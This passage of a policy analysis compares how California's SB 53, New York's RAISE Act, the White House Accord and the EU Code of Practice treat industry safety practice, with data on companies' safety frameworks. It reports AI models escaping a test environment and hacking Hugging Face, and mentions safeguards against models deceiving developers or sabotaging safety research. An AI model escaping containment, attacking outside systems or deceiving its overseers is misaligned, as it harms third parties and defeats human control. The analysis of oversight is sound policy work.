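Because the main enforceable duty is to keep one's own promises, a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Suppose one company commits to retraining a copy of every model on dangerous tasks before release, and a rival commits to "testing that reflects industry practice". If both skip the retraining test to meet a deadline, the first has broken its framework. The second can reply that it never promised that test, and the Attorney General would then have to establish what industry practice was, without guidance from the statute.

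The first company could also have deleted the commitment. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, but it sets no standard for the justification and does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Because the company has 30 days to publish the change, the public might learn of it only after the model's release.

Providers also have reasons to write detailed frameworks. Customers and employees read them, and a provider that has signed the EU's Code must maintain a state-of-the-art framework for the AI Office. If it uses the same framework in California, it can be penalized there for breaking promises it made to satisfy the EU. It could avoid this by writing a separate, less detailed framework for California, but the difference would be awkward to explain.

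### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, days after the company released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework prescribes special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their makers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

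OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It also said that its tests and its own experts had not found such autonomy in the model. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

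The argument was entirely about what OpenAI had promised. It did not depend on whether other providers would have used the safeguards or, strictly speaking, on whether the model was safe without them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

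SB 53's reporting requirement is also limited. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

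OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The companies could have adopted the same monitoring as a shared best practice without an amendment, but SB 53 would not have required any of them to follow it.

### SB 1047 and the other state laws

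In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a public body, the Board of Frontier Models, within the state government. According to the Assembly committee, the board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and helped to establish auditing standards. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and CIO Dive reported that one of his objections was that it failed to address smaller companies.

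SB 53 was narrower from the start, and its opponents narrowed it further. Amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Without auditors, the Attorney General has to rely largely on what companies publish, incident reports, and whistleblowers, whom the law protects if they report a breach.

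New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could have applied that test even to a company whose framework matched its competitors'. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists "industry consensus best practices" among the subjects that a framework must cover.

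New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will hold it. Depending on the scope of that power, the office might be able to specify what a company must write about industry consensus, or how the company should establish that a consensus exists. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

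Illinois added annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The objection has some force, since an auditor can't easily verify a promise to follow industry practice. But a company can make the audit less subjective by writing a more precise framework.

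The state laws are also shaping the industry practice they refer to. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If other providers do the same, their frameworks will be similar partly because they cover the same subjects required by law. The industry would then agree on which subjects to cover, but perhaps much less on what to do about them.

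### Federal policy before the Accord

The White House's National Policy Framework of March 2026, a proposal Congress has not enacted, favours industry-led standards over a new federal rulemaking body. It would also override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Depending on how Congress worded such a law, states might no longer be able to require companies to keep their published promises, while the industry would still write the standards.

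Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the government rather than the industry measures what models can do. The order created a voluntary process in which the government examines the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as Newsday (2026) reported. Security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models the process covers. However, testing a model's abilities does not establish which safeguards are adequate, and a company cannot use a classified benchmark to show the public that its precautions are good enough.

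The administration also kept the details of the review process private. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with openly downloadable models were unsure whether they could submit them. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates urged the president to publish the framework.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

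The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

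The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company sets those intentions, so an auditor could give a clean report on a weak safeguard that worked as designed. Common standards would give auditors a firmer basis for testing, but the Accord contains none. Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the Accord also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

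The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. If Congress did so, it would likely base the statute's text on practices that six companies had worked out among themselves.

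### The "minimum internal standards" of December

The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and announced deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

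The quoted statement does not specify whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write its own. "Internal" suggests that each company sets its own, while "minimum" suggests a baseline for all of them, which would fit their promise to establish standards together. Both could be true if the companies agreed on a short common list and each then added to it.

If the companies share a minimum standard, an outsider could compare them and notice if one fell short. If each company writes its own, the arrangement resembles SB 53 without enforcement by the Attorney General. Either way, the order of the dates is odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards.

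### The Code, SB 53 and the Accord compared

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the practice | Providers define best practice by what they accept; the state of the art is a question of fact | Each company, in its own framework; the law mentions industry consensus but does not define it | The six signatories, together or separately |
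| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in most cases | The Attorney General, without compulsory audits | An internal team, an auditor that the company hires and a board committee |
| What follows a breach | The company can no longer rely on the Code to show compliance, and risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover if it has breached the AI Act | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No legal penalty under the Accord |

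Industry consensus has the most legal effect in the EU, where a company can cite it to defend a safeguard and the AI Office can cite it against a company that lags behind. In California, a company gains little by proving that its competitors act the same way, because the Attorney General will compare its conduct with the company's own framework. Under the Accord, the companies still have to reach a consensus, and no public authority has to approve it.

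The companies whose agreement matters also differ between the United States and the EU. Meta signed the Accord but not the Code, while Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI did the reverse. Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, takes part in the American meetings. A practice could therefore have the support of all six companies at those meetings and still lack the support of several providers whose opinions count in the EU.

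Standards from the Accord could nevertheless acquire legal force elsewhere. If the six companies agree on how to keep a model inside its test environment, the ones that SB 53 covers will have an obvious candidate for an industry-consensus best practice to discuss in their frameworks. A company that commits in its framework to following the standard can be fined in California for breaking it. In the EU, the agreement would be evidence of what providers accept, and the AI Office could ask a signatory of the Code why it does less. But a company that has not signed the Code and leaves the standard out of its Californian framework could ignore the standard without breaching either.

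## What are the reasons for letting providers' practice set the standard?

Most people who argue for relying on providers' practice want providers to have a large part in writing the rules. That is a weaker position than the Code's glossary, which defines best practice by what providers accept. Their arguments, several of them good, still bear on that definition.

### Who understands the models

Before drafting of the Code began, Padova and Thess (2024) argued in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the technology trade association CCIA, that providers' expertise made them best placed to advise on workable rules and that the AI Office should give their input more weight than other people's. They pointed out that few companies develop general-purpose models and that the Office, which had opened in May 2024, had yet to recruit a substantial part of its planned staff of 140. They also cited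 Article 56 of the AI Act, under which the Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while other stakeholders may only "support" the process.

Providers also decide who sees a model before its release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of six providers, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that to repeat a company's test, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. It adds that few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. People in the industry also doubt that the US government's testing centre has the expertise or money to examine frontier models properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code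 also worried about the AI Office's staffing.

All this makes providers the right people to ask how a model behaves, but it gives them no special authority on how much risk the public should bear. Suppose a company's engineers establish that a filter stops 98 of every 100 requests for help with a pathogen. Perhaps nobody is better qualified to measure that. But whether the other two are tolerable depends on what could follow from them and who would be hurt, and an engineer's opinion on that question counts for no more than a nurse's. The companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, agrees. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which it published, leaves the final decision on acceptable risk to "inclusive public discourse" and to governance structures that represent collective values.

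The Code's definition of best practice mixes the two questions. A company that accepts a filter as the best way to mitigate a risk has already weighed safety against cost and the harmless requests that a stricter filter would refuse.

Providers' knowledge also has gaps. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside help in classified or highly specialised fields, where a provider may lack the necessary data or expertise. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that organisational bias may also give internal testers blind spots. Companies can also choose to share their access. ETV Bharat reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Providers' exclusive access is therefore at least as good a reason to open the models to outsiders as to defer to the providers.

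### Speed, and the record of the standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act, and their delays are the best evidence for the argument from speed. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the lack of standards was a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. Prović writes that this route can take years, far too long for the rules on general-purpose models, which applied from August 2025. The Code took less than a year, though it came out about ten weeks after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

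Providers can move faster than that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists six issue briefs and a technical report for the first seven months of 2026, on subjects as new as the security of AI agents. A company can change its own tests without waiting for a publication.

Detailed rules also need updating, and Padova and Thess warned that constant updates to the Code would cost money and undermine legal certainty. Worse, legislators may pick the wrong measure and then be stuck with it. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a plausible example. Prović calls it a crude proxy, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. The Forum suggests using such a threshold only as a first filter and then comparing the new model with a reference model. A benchmark written into law could have been an even worse choice, because a test stops being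 informative once most models score near the top. If the law leaves the method open, one company's mistake doesn't bind its competitors, and they can try something better.

That last advantage comes from variety, however, which consensus reduces. Once the AI Office treats a method as best practice, a company can defend copying it more easily than trying something new. Recital (f) of the Code, which gives credit for new methods that are equally safe, only partly offsets this.

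Rapid change also makes the law less certain. If frequent updates to a written code make the law hard to follow, a benchmark that changes whenever companies change their practice must be even harder to follow, unless someone records and publishes each change. The Frontier Model Forum does some of this, but not in a form that a regulator could easily enforce. It describes its report on capability assessments as a "field-wide perspective" rather than an account of any single company's method, so readers can't tell which company does what. On biological risks, members' preliminary view is that some information about safety tests should go only to trusted experts and some should stay private, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). There are sound security reasons for this, but a regulator can't hold the rest of the industry to a practice it doesn't know about.

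### Measures that somebody already uses

If a company already uses a safeguard, its competitors can't easily claim that the safeguard is impossible. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, used this argument against 46 European chief executives who wanted to pause the AI Act for two years. Caroli had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the consultations on the Code. They wrote that the rules reflected what many companies already did, and that the Frontier Model Forum had acknowledged at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the Code largely matched industry best practice. The Code was then in its second draft, which still had numerical targets for evaluations.

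*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the same logic to safeguards by proposing a minimum standard based on publicly known attacks that some developers can already stop.

A safety measure can be feasible for companies without being sufficient. If every provider used a filter that a skilled user could bypass in a day, the filter would clearly be feasible but still not good enough.

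The feasibility argument supports using the most careful provider as the benchmark at least as well as it supports the glossary's benchmark, which depends on providers agreeing. One company's use of a safeguard is enough to show that it can work, whether or not the others accept it as the best.

### Rules that companies recognise

Because signing the Code is voluntary, Padova and Thess thought it had to be attractive to providers, who would otherwise rely on their own compliance arrangements. If a rule matches a company's existing procedures, the company already has staff who can follow it and has less reason to oppose it. Companies that sell worldwide also benefit if regulators in different countries refer to the same practices. The Code goes some way towards this because, according to Prović, everything except its copyright rules builds on principles that earlier international agreements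 already shared.

The record of earlier EU codes is mixed, as Padova and Thess admit. A 2020 study for the Commission found that the code on disinformation had produced positive results. But under the EU's data protection regulation, regulators had approved only two transnational codes and six national ones by 2024, and legal observers blamed the cost and the burdensome procedure. The Code's definition avoids that problem because no authority has to approve a practice before it counts as best practice.

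Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) observes that companies complained loudly about the AI Code and then mostly signed it. Google signed while warning that the Code could slow down AI in Europe. Chatham House thinks the companies signed to avoid the risk of non-compliance and damage to their reputations. If so, they signed more because of the law behind the Code than because its contents were familiar. Meta refused to sign, although the Forum, of which it is a member, had found an earlier draft close to industry practice.

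Companies' willingness to comply is a poor measure of a safety rule, because they would comply most readily with a rule that required them to change nothing.

### A benchmark that can rise without new legislation

If the law refers to current practice, the legal minimum can rise as practice improves. Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread before any law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had followed by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Code and SB 53 later built on what the companies had done. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an independent comparison of the frameworks with international risk management standards, is fairly favourable to them. It credits them with agility and with concrete mechanisms, such as levels of ability that trigger precautions. It presents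 frameworks and formal standards as able to strengthen each other, which is a more modest role for company practice than the glossary gives it.

The industry deserves less credit for the frameworks than it first seems, because most of those companies published theirs partly under public pressure, after promising governments at the Seoul summit that they would. A benchmark tied to practice also rises or falls with that practice, and the definition does nothing to push it upwards.

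### The Frontier Model Forum and its reports

The Frontier Model Forum is the most likely place for providers to write down their consensus, if they do so anywhere. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, its director named the same six members to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Each member has an executive on the board. The Forum says that to join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute. The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

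The Frontier Model Forum's first mandate is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. It also runs an agreement for members to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. Members have also used the Forum to protect their commercial interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through it about competitors, especially in China, that train cheaper models on the output of theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

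The Frontier Model Forum published five technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026 on how to put safety frameworks into practice. Its shorter brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risks. Members agree more on which dangers to look for than on how much risk is acceptable.

| Subject | What members largely agree on | What remains open |
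|---|---|---|
| Risks to cover | Weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour; every member's framework covers at least two | How likely each harm is and how to mitigate it |
| Thresholds | One threshold for dangerous abilities, then another for whether the risk is acceptable after safeguards | Whether to measure risk from a fixed date or against what is already available |
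| Cyberattacks | Concern about models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, or that carry out whole attacks alone | How much help is "significant" |
| Outside assessment | It can confirm or supplement internal work | When to use it, for what purpose and by what method |

The choice of baseline can change the result of a risk assessment. In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. A model that gives the same dangerous help as a competitor's could therefore count as a serious risk under Anthropic's approach and as no new risk under Meta's.

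The gap in security is more awkward because several frameworks define a dangerous model partly by whether it could break into a well-protected system. One of Meta's thresholds, for example, mentions a corporate network protected by best practice. Yet the Frontier Model Forum found "limited consensus" on what best practice in security is, and suggested that companies may still need to agree on what "state of the art" security means. A regulator who looked to the industry for a definition would find that companies were still working one out.

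A signatory of the Code could still cite a Frontier Model Forum report to show that providers accept a practice. The report would be better evidence than most, but not conclusive, because Mistral AI and xAI have signed the safety chapter without belonging to the Forum. The Forum also presents the practices in its report on outside assessment as current and emerging ones "rather than prescribed standards", and eight of its 18 issue briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. Its newest shared method, a scale for rating techniques that get round a model's safeguards against cyberattacks, is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, according to its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

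### Plans for a stronger standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a standards body that does more than publish reports. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three were working on one, and its model is FINRA, the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

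The companies had first hoped to build a framework with the US government. The White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would address one objection to relying on industry practice, which is that nobody is responsible for writing the practice down. But some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little part in setting its standards.

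Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta argues that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Unless Meta changes its mind, the authority's standards would lack the support of one of the Forum's six members.

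## What do providers agree on today, and how far is it from the best among them?

Providers' safety frameworks are the fullest public record of which practices they accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), at least 12 companies had published one by November 2025, more than twice the number at the start of that year. These companies include the best-known providers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and some much smaller ones, such as the coding start-up Magic.

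These frameworks have a good deal in common if one describes their practices loosely, but much less if one describes them more exactly. The Code's glossary doesn't specify how exact the description has to be.

### What most frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements and counts how many of the twelve frameworks contain each. METR is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

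| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
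| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

All nine elements would count as accepted under a simple majority rule, but only the first three would under a unanimity rule. Those three are not very demanding. A company meets the second, for example, by stating that it intends to set up some kind of oversight.

The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated research. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend. Cohere's largely covers other dangers, including malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

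Providers agree most specifically on biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a threshold for a model that gives serious help with a known weapon to somebody with only a basic scientific or technical education. But they use words like "significantly" and "meaningful" to describe serious help, and providers measure it against different baselines here too. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI.

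Some evidence suggests that providers act on this agreement. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. This gives regulators a strong example of an accepted practice, since three competitors wrote down similar thresholds and then took precautions when they could no longer be sure their models were below them.

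### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

METR counts an element as present however weak it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded how firm and detailed the same twelve companies' commitments were. They did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

The researchers scored every company on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. The criteria come from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. The scale continues through 75% and 90% to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers did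 the first scoring, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted criteria by how important they considered them. Stelling and colleagues scored each company and also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a provider would get if it adopted, for every criterion, the best commitment made by any of the twelve companies.

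| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards, security and monitoring) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. A provider that copied its competitors' best commitments would score three times the median score.

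Copying would help much less with safeguards against misuse, where the Code lets a signatory rely on best practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40% on these safeguards, and the peer ceiling is also 40%. For security the ceiling is 74%, because Amazon wrote nearly three pages on subjects such as encryption. Security teams could draw on decades of ordinary cybersecurity, but there is no comparable tradition of preventing chatbots from helping someone commit a crime such as poisoning.

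The two comparisons sometimes give different results for the same practice. METR counts OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the nine companies whose frameworks cover the timing or frequency of evaluations. SaferAI's researchers, who looked for a commitment to test at regular intervals, gave all three 0% on evaluation frequency. Anthropic scored 100% for intervals based on both time and computing power, and Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. So most providers accept that they should test models at certain stages, but most do not commit to a schedule. "Regular evaluation" is therefore an accepted practice only if it means testing at certain stages.

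### What the scores can't tell

The scores are low partly because of the standard used. Stelling and colleagues chose it themselves and call it aspirational, and it draws on industries that had decades to develop their methods. An overall score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what it should. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is more informative because both are measured against the same standard, though different criteria or weights would change the gap too.

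The researchers graded written commitments, not conduct, so a careful company scores badly if its framework is terse, and a careless one can score well by promising a lot. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The scores also don't measure how good a commitment is, so a company can earn a high mark for a precise threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

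The peer ceiling on 16 of the 65 criteria comes from a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in model abilities. Perhaps the leaders could learn from those companies, but a company with less capable models may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises, since it is less likely to have to carry them out soon. The peer ceiling shows that some company was willing to write each commitment down, which is weaker evidence of feasibility than a company having carried it out.

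Finally, the frameworks have changed. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that omits its earlier promise to pause on its own. The scores apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic's 34% in particular may be out of date.

### Three different scores for risk governance

Risk governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge those decisions and who checks the results, is the clearest example of how much the meaning of "what providers accept" matters. It requires no new science, and banks and nuclear operators have long practised it. The twelve companies' scores for risk governance were 49% for Anthropic, 38% for G42 (an Emirati company), 35% for OpenAI, 25% for Microsoft, 23% for NVIDIA, 21% for Amazon, 18% for Naver, 16% for xAI, 15% for Meta, 12% for Google DeepMind, 10% for Magic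 and 7% for Cohere.

The same twelve documents give three different benchmarks, depending on how "what providers accept" is defined. If it means what the typical company has committed to, the benchmark is the median, about 20%. If it means the most complete set of commitments by any one company, it is Anthropic's 49%. If it means every commitment made by at least one company, it is the peer ceiling of 75%.

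Decision-making, a part of the governance score with four equally weighted criteria, is the simplest example of the arithmetic. Microsoft scores highest on naming the people responsible for each risk (75%), and G42 scores highest on having a risk committee of senior managers (90%). Six companies share the top score on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model (75%). NVIDIA scores highest on emergency procedures (75%), partly because it promises regular safety drills. These four top scores average about 79%. The best single company on decision-making is G42, with 54%. Its strong committee raises its score, but naming no owners for individual risks lowers it.

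The median company's score also slightly overstates consensus. The Code's definition concerns individual practices, so a closer measure would take the median score on each criterion and combine them using the study's weights. That gives only about 13%, because companies tend to be strong on different criteria. Naver, for example, scores 90% for its board's role in risk decisions and almost nothing on many other criteria. Taking the lowest score on each criterion, which is roughly what all twelve companies commit to, gives about 1%.

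| Reading of "what providers accept" | Governance score |
|---|---|
| What all twelve commit to, criterion by criterion | About 1% |
| The middle commitment on each criterion | About 13% |
| The median company | About 20% |
| The best single company | 49% |
| The best commitment on each criterion (peer ceiling) | 75% |

The choice of companies matters less. The Code counts only providers of models with systemic risk, which may exclude some of the twelve. Among the five companies with the most capable models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), the median falls to 16% and the peer ceiling to just over 60%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that matters because G42 scored well. Leaving G42 out lowers the median to 18% and the ceiling to about 70%, so the conflict doesn't explain the gap between them.

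Stelling and colleagues call the top-scoring commitments "leading practices" rather than "best practices" in the Code's sense. Whether a commitment is a best practice under the Code depends on what other providers think of it. The low figures don't measure providers' opinions either, because a company may well believe in a safeguard it hasn't adopted.

### What experts accepted in 2023

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of what people in the industry believe, though it is old. The survey presented experts with 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do. Of the 92 people invited from those companies, universities and civil society, 51 answered. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities, commission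 outside audits, restrict how people use their models and have testers attack the models. Respondents from AI companies agreed more, on average, than those from universities or civil society.

Two and a half years later, companies had written some of this into their frameworks. All twelve had safeguards on released models, and ten scored at least 50% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model. They had done much less about outside audits. Only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to regular outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, and Anthropic limited its reviews to procedure.

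The gap is widest for offices and committees that can check management. In 2023, the experts supported a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team. In SaferAI's study, the median score for an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in any detail. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

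The survey's respondents spoke for themselves, not their employers, and did not have to pay for the practices they supported. The sample was also small, at 51 people, and those who cared about safety may have been more likely to reply. But if the AI Office formally asked providers the same questions and counted their answers as acceptance, it might find a consensus well above the 13% or 20% that their written commitments suggest.

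### Practices that no provider has adopted

On a few criteria, even the highest company score is close to zero. All twelve companies scored 0% on non-interference because none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Immature science is an unlikely explanation, since a company could grant evaluators that freedom in a contract. The company would then lose control over bad news, which is presumably why none has promised it. But a benchmark based on existing commitments, however it combines them, cannot require something that no company has committed to.

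Providers also do little to look for unknown kinds of risk before release. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

No company states the maximum risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI comes closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

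These omissions are easier to excuse than the one on non-interference. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance methods exist but companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods for risk analysis may still need to be invented. If so, even providers that wanted to agree on a number would struggle to justify one.

### Company grades from 2026

The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, an advocacy group, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The experts considered the companies' conduct and research as well as their written frameworks.

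Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. On governance and accountability, the best grade was Anthropic's B and the median was a D-. The experts used different methods from SaferAI's and graded a partly different group of companies, but they too found the typical provider far behind the leader.

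By the index's grades, Anthropic would gain little from copying other companies' best practices, because it already leads in five of the six areas. SaferAI's study shows more room for improvement, with a peer ceiling 20 percentage points above Anthropic's overall score. Much of the difference probably comes from how narrow the categories are. SaferAI uses 65 narrow criteria, so a weaker company has many chances to be best at something, and each one raises the ceiling.

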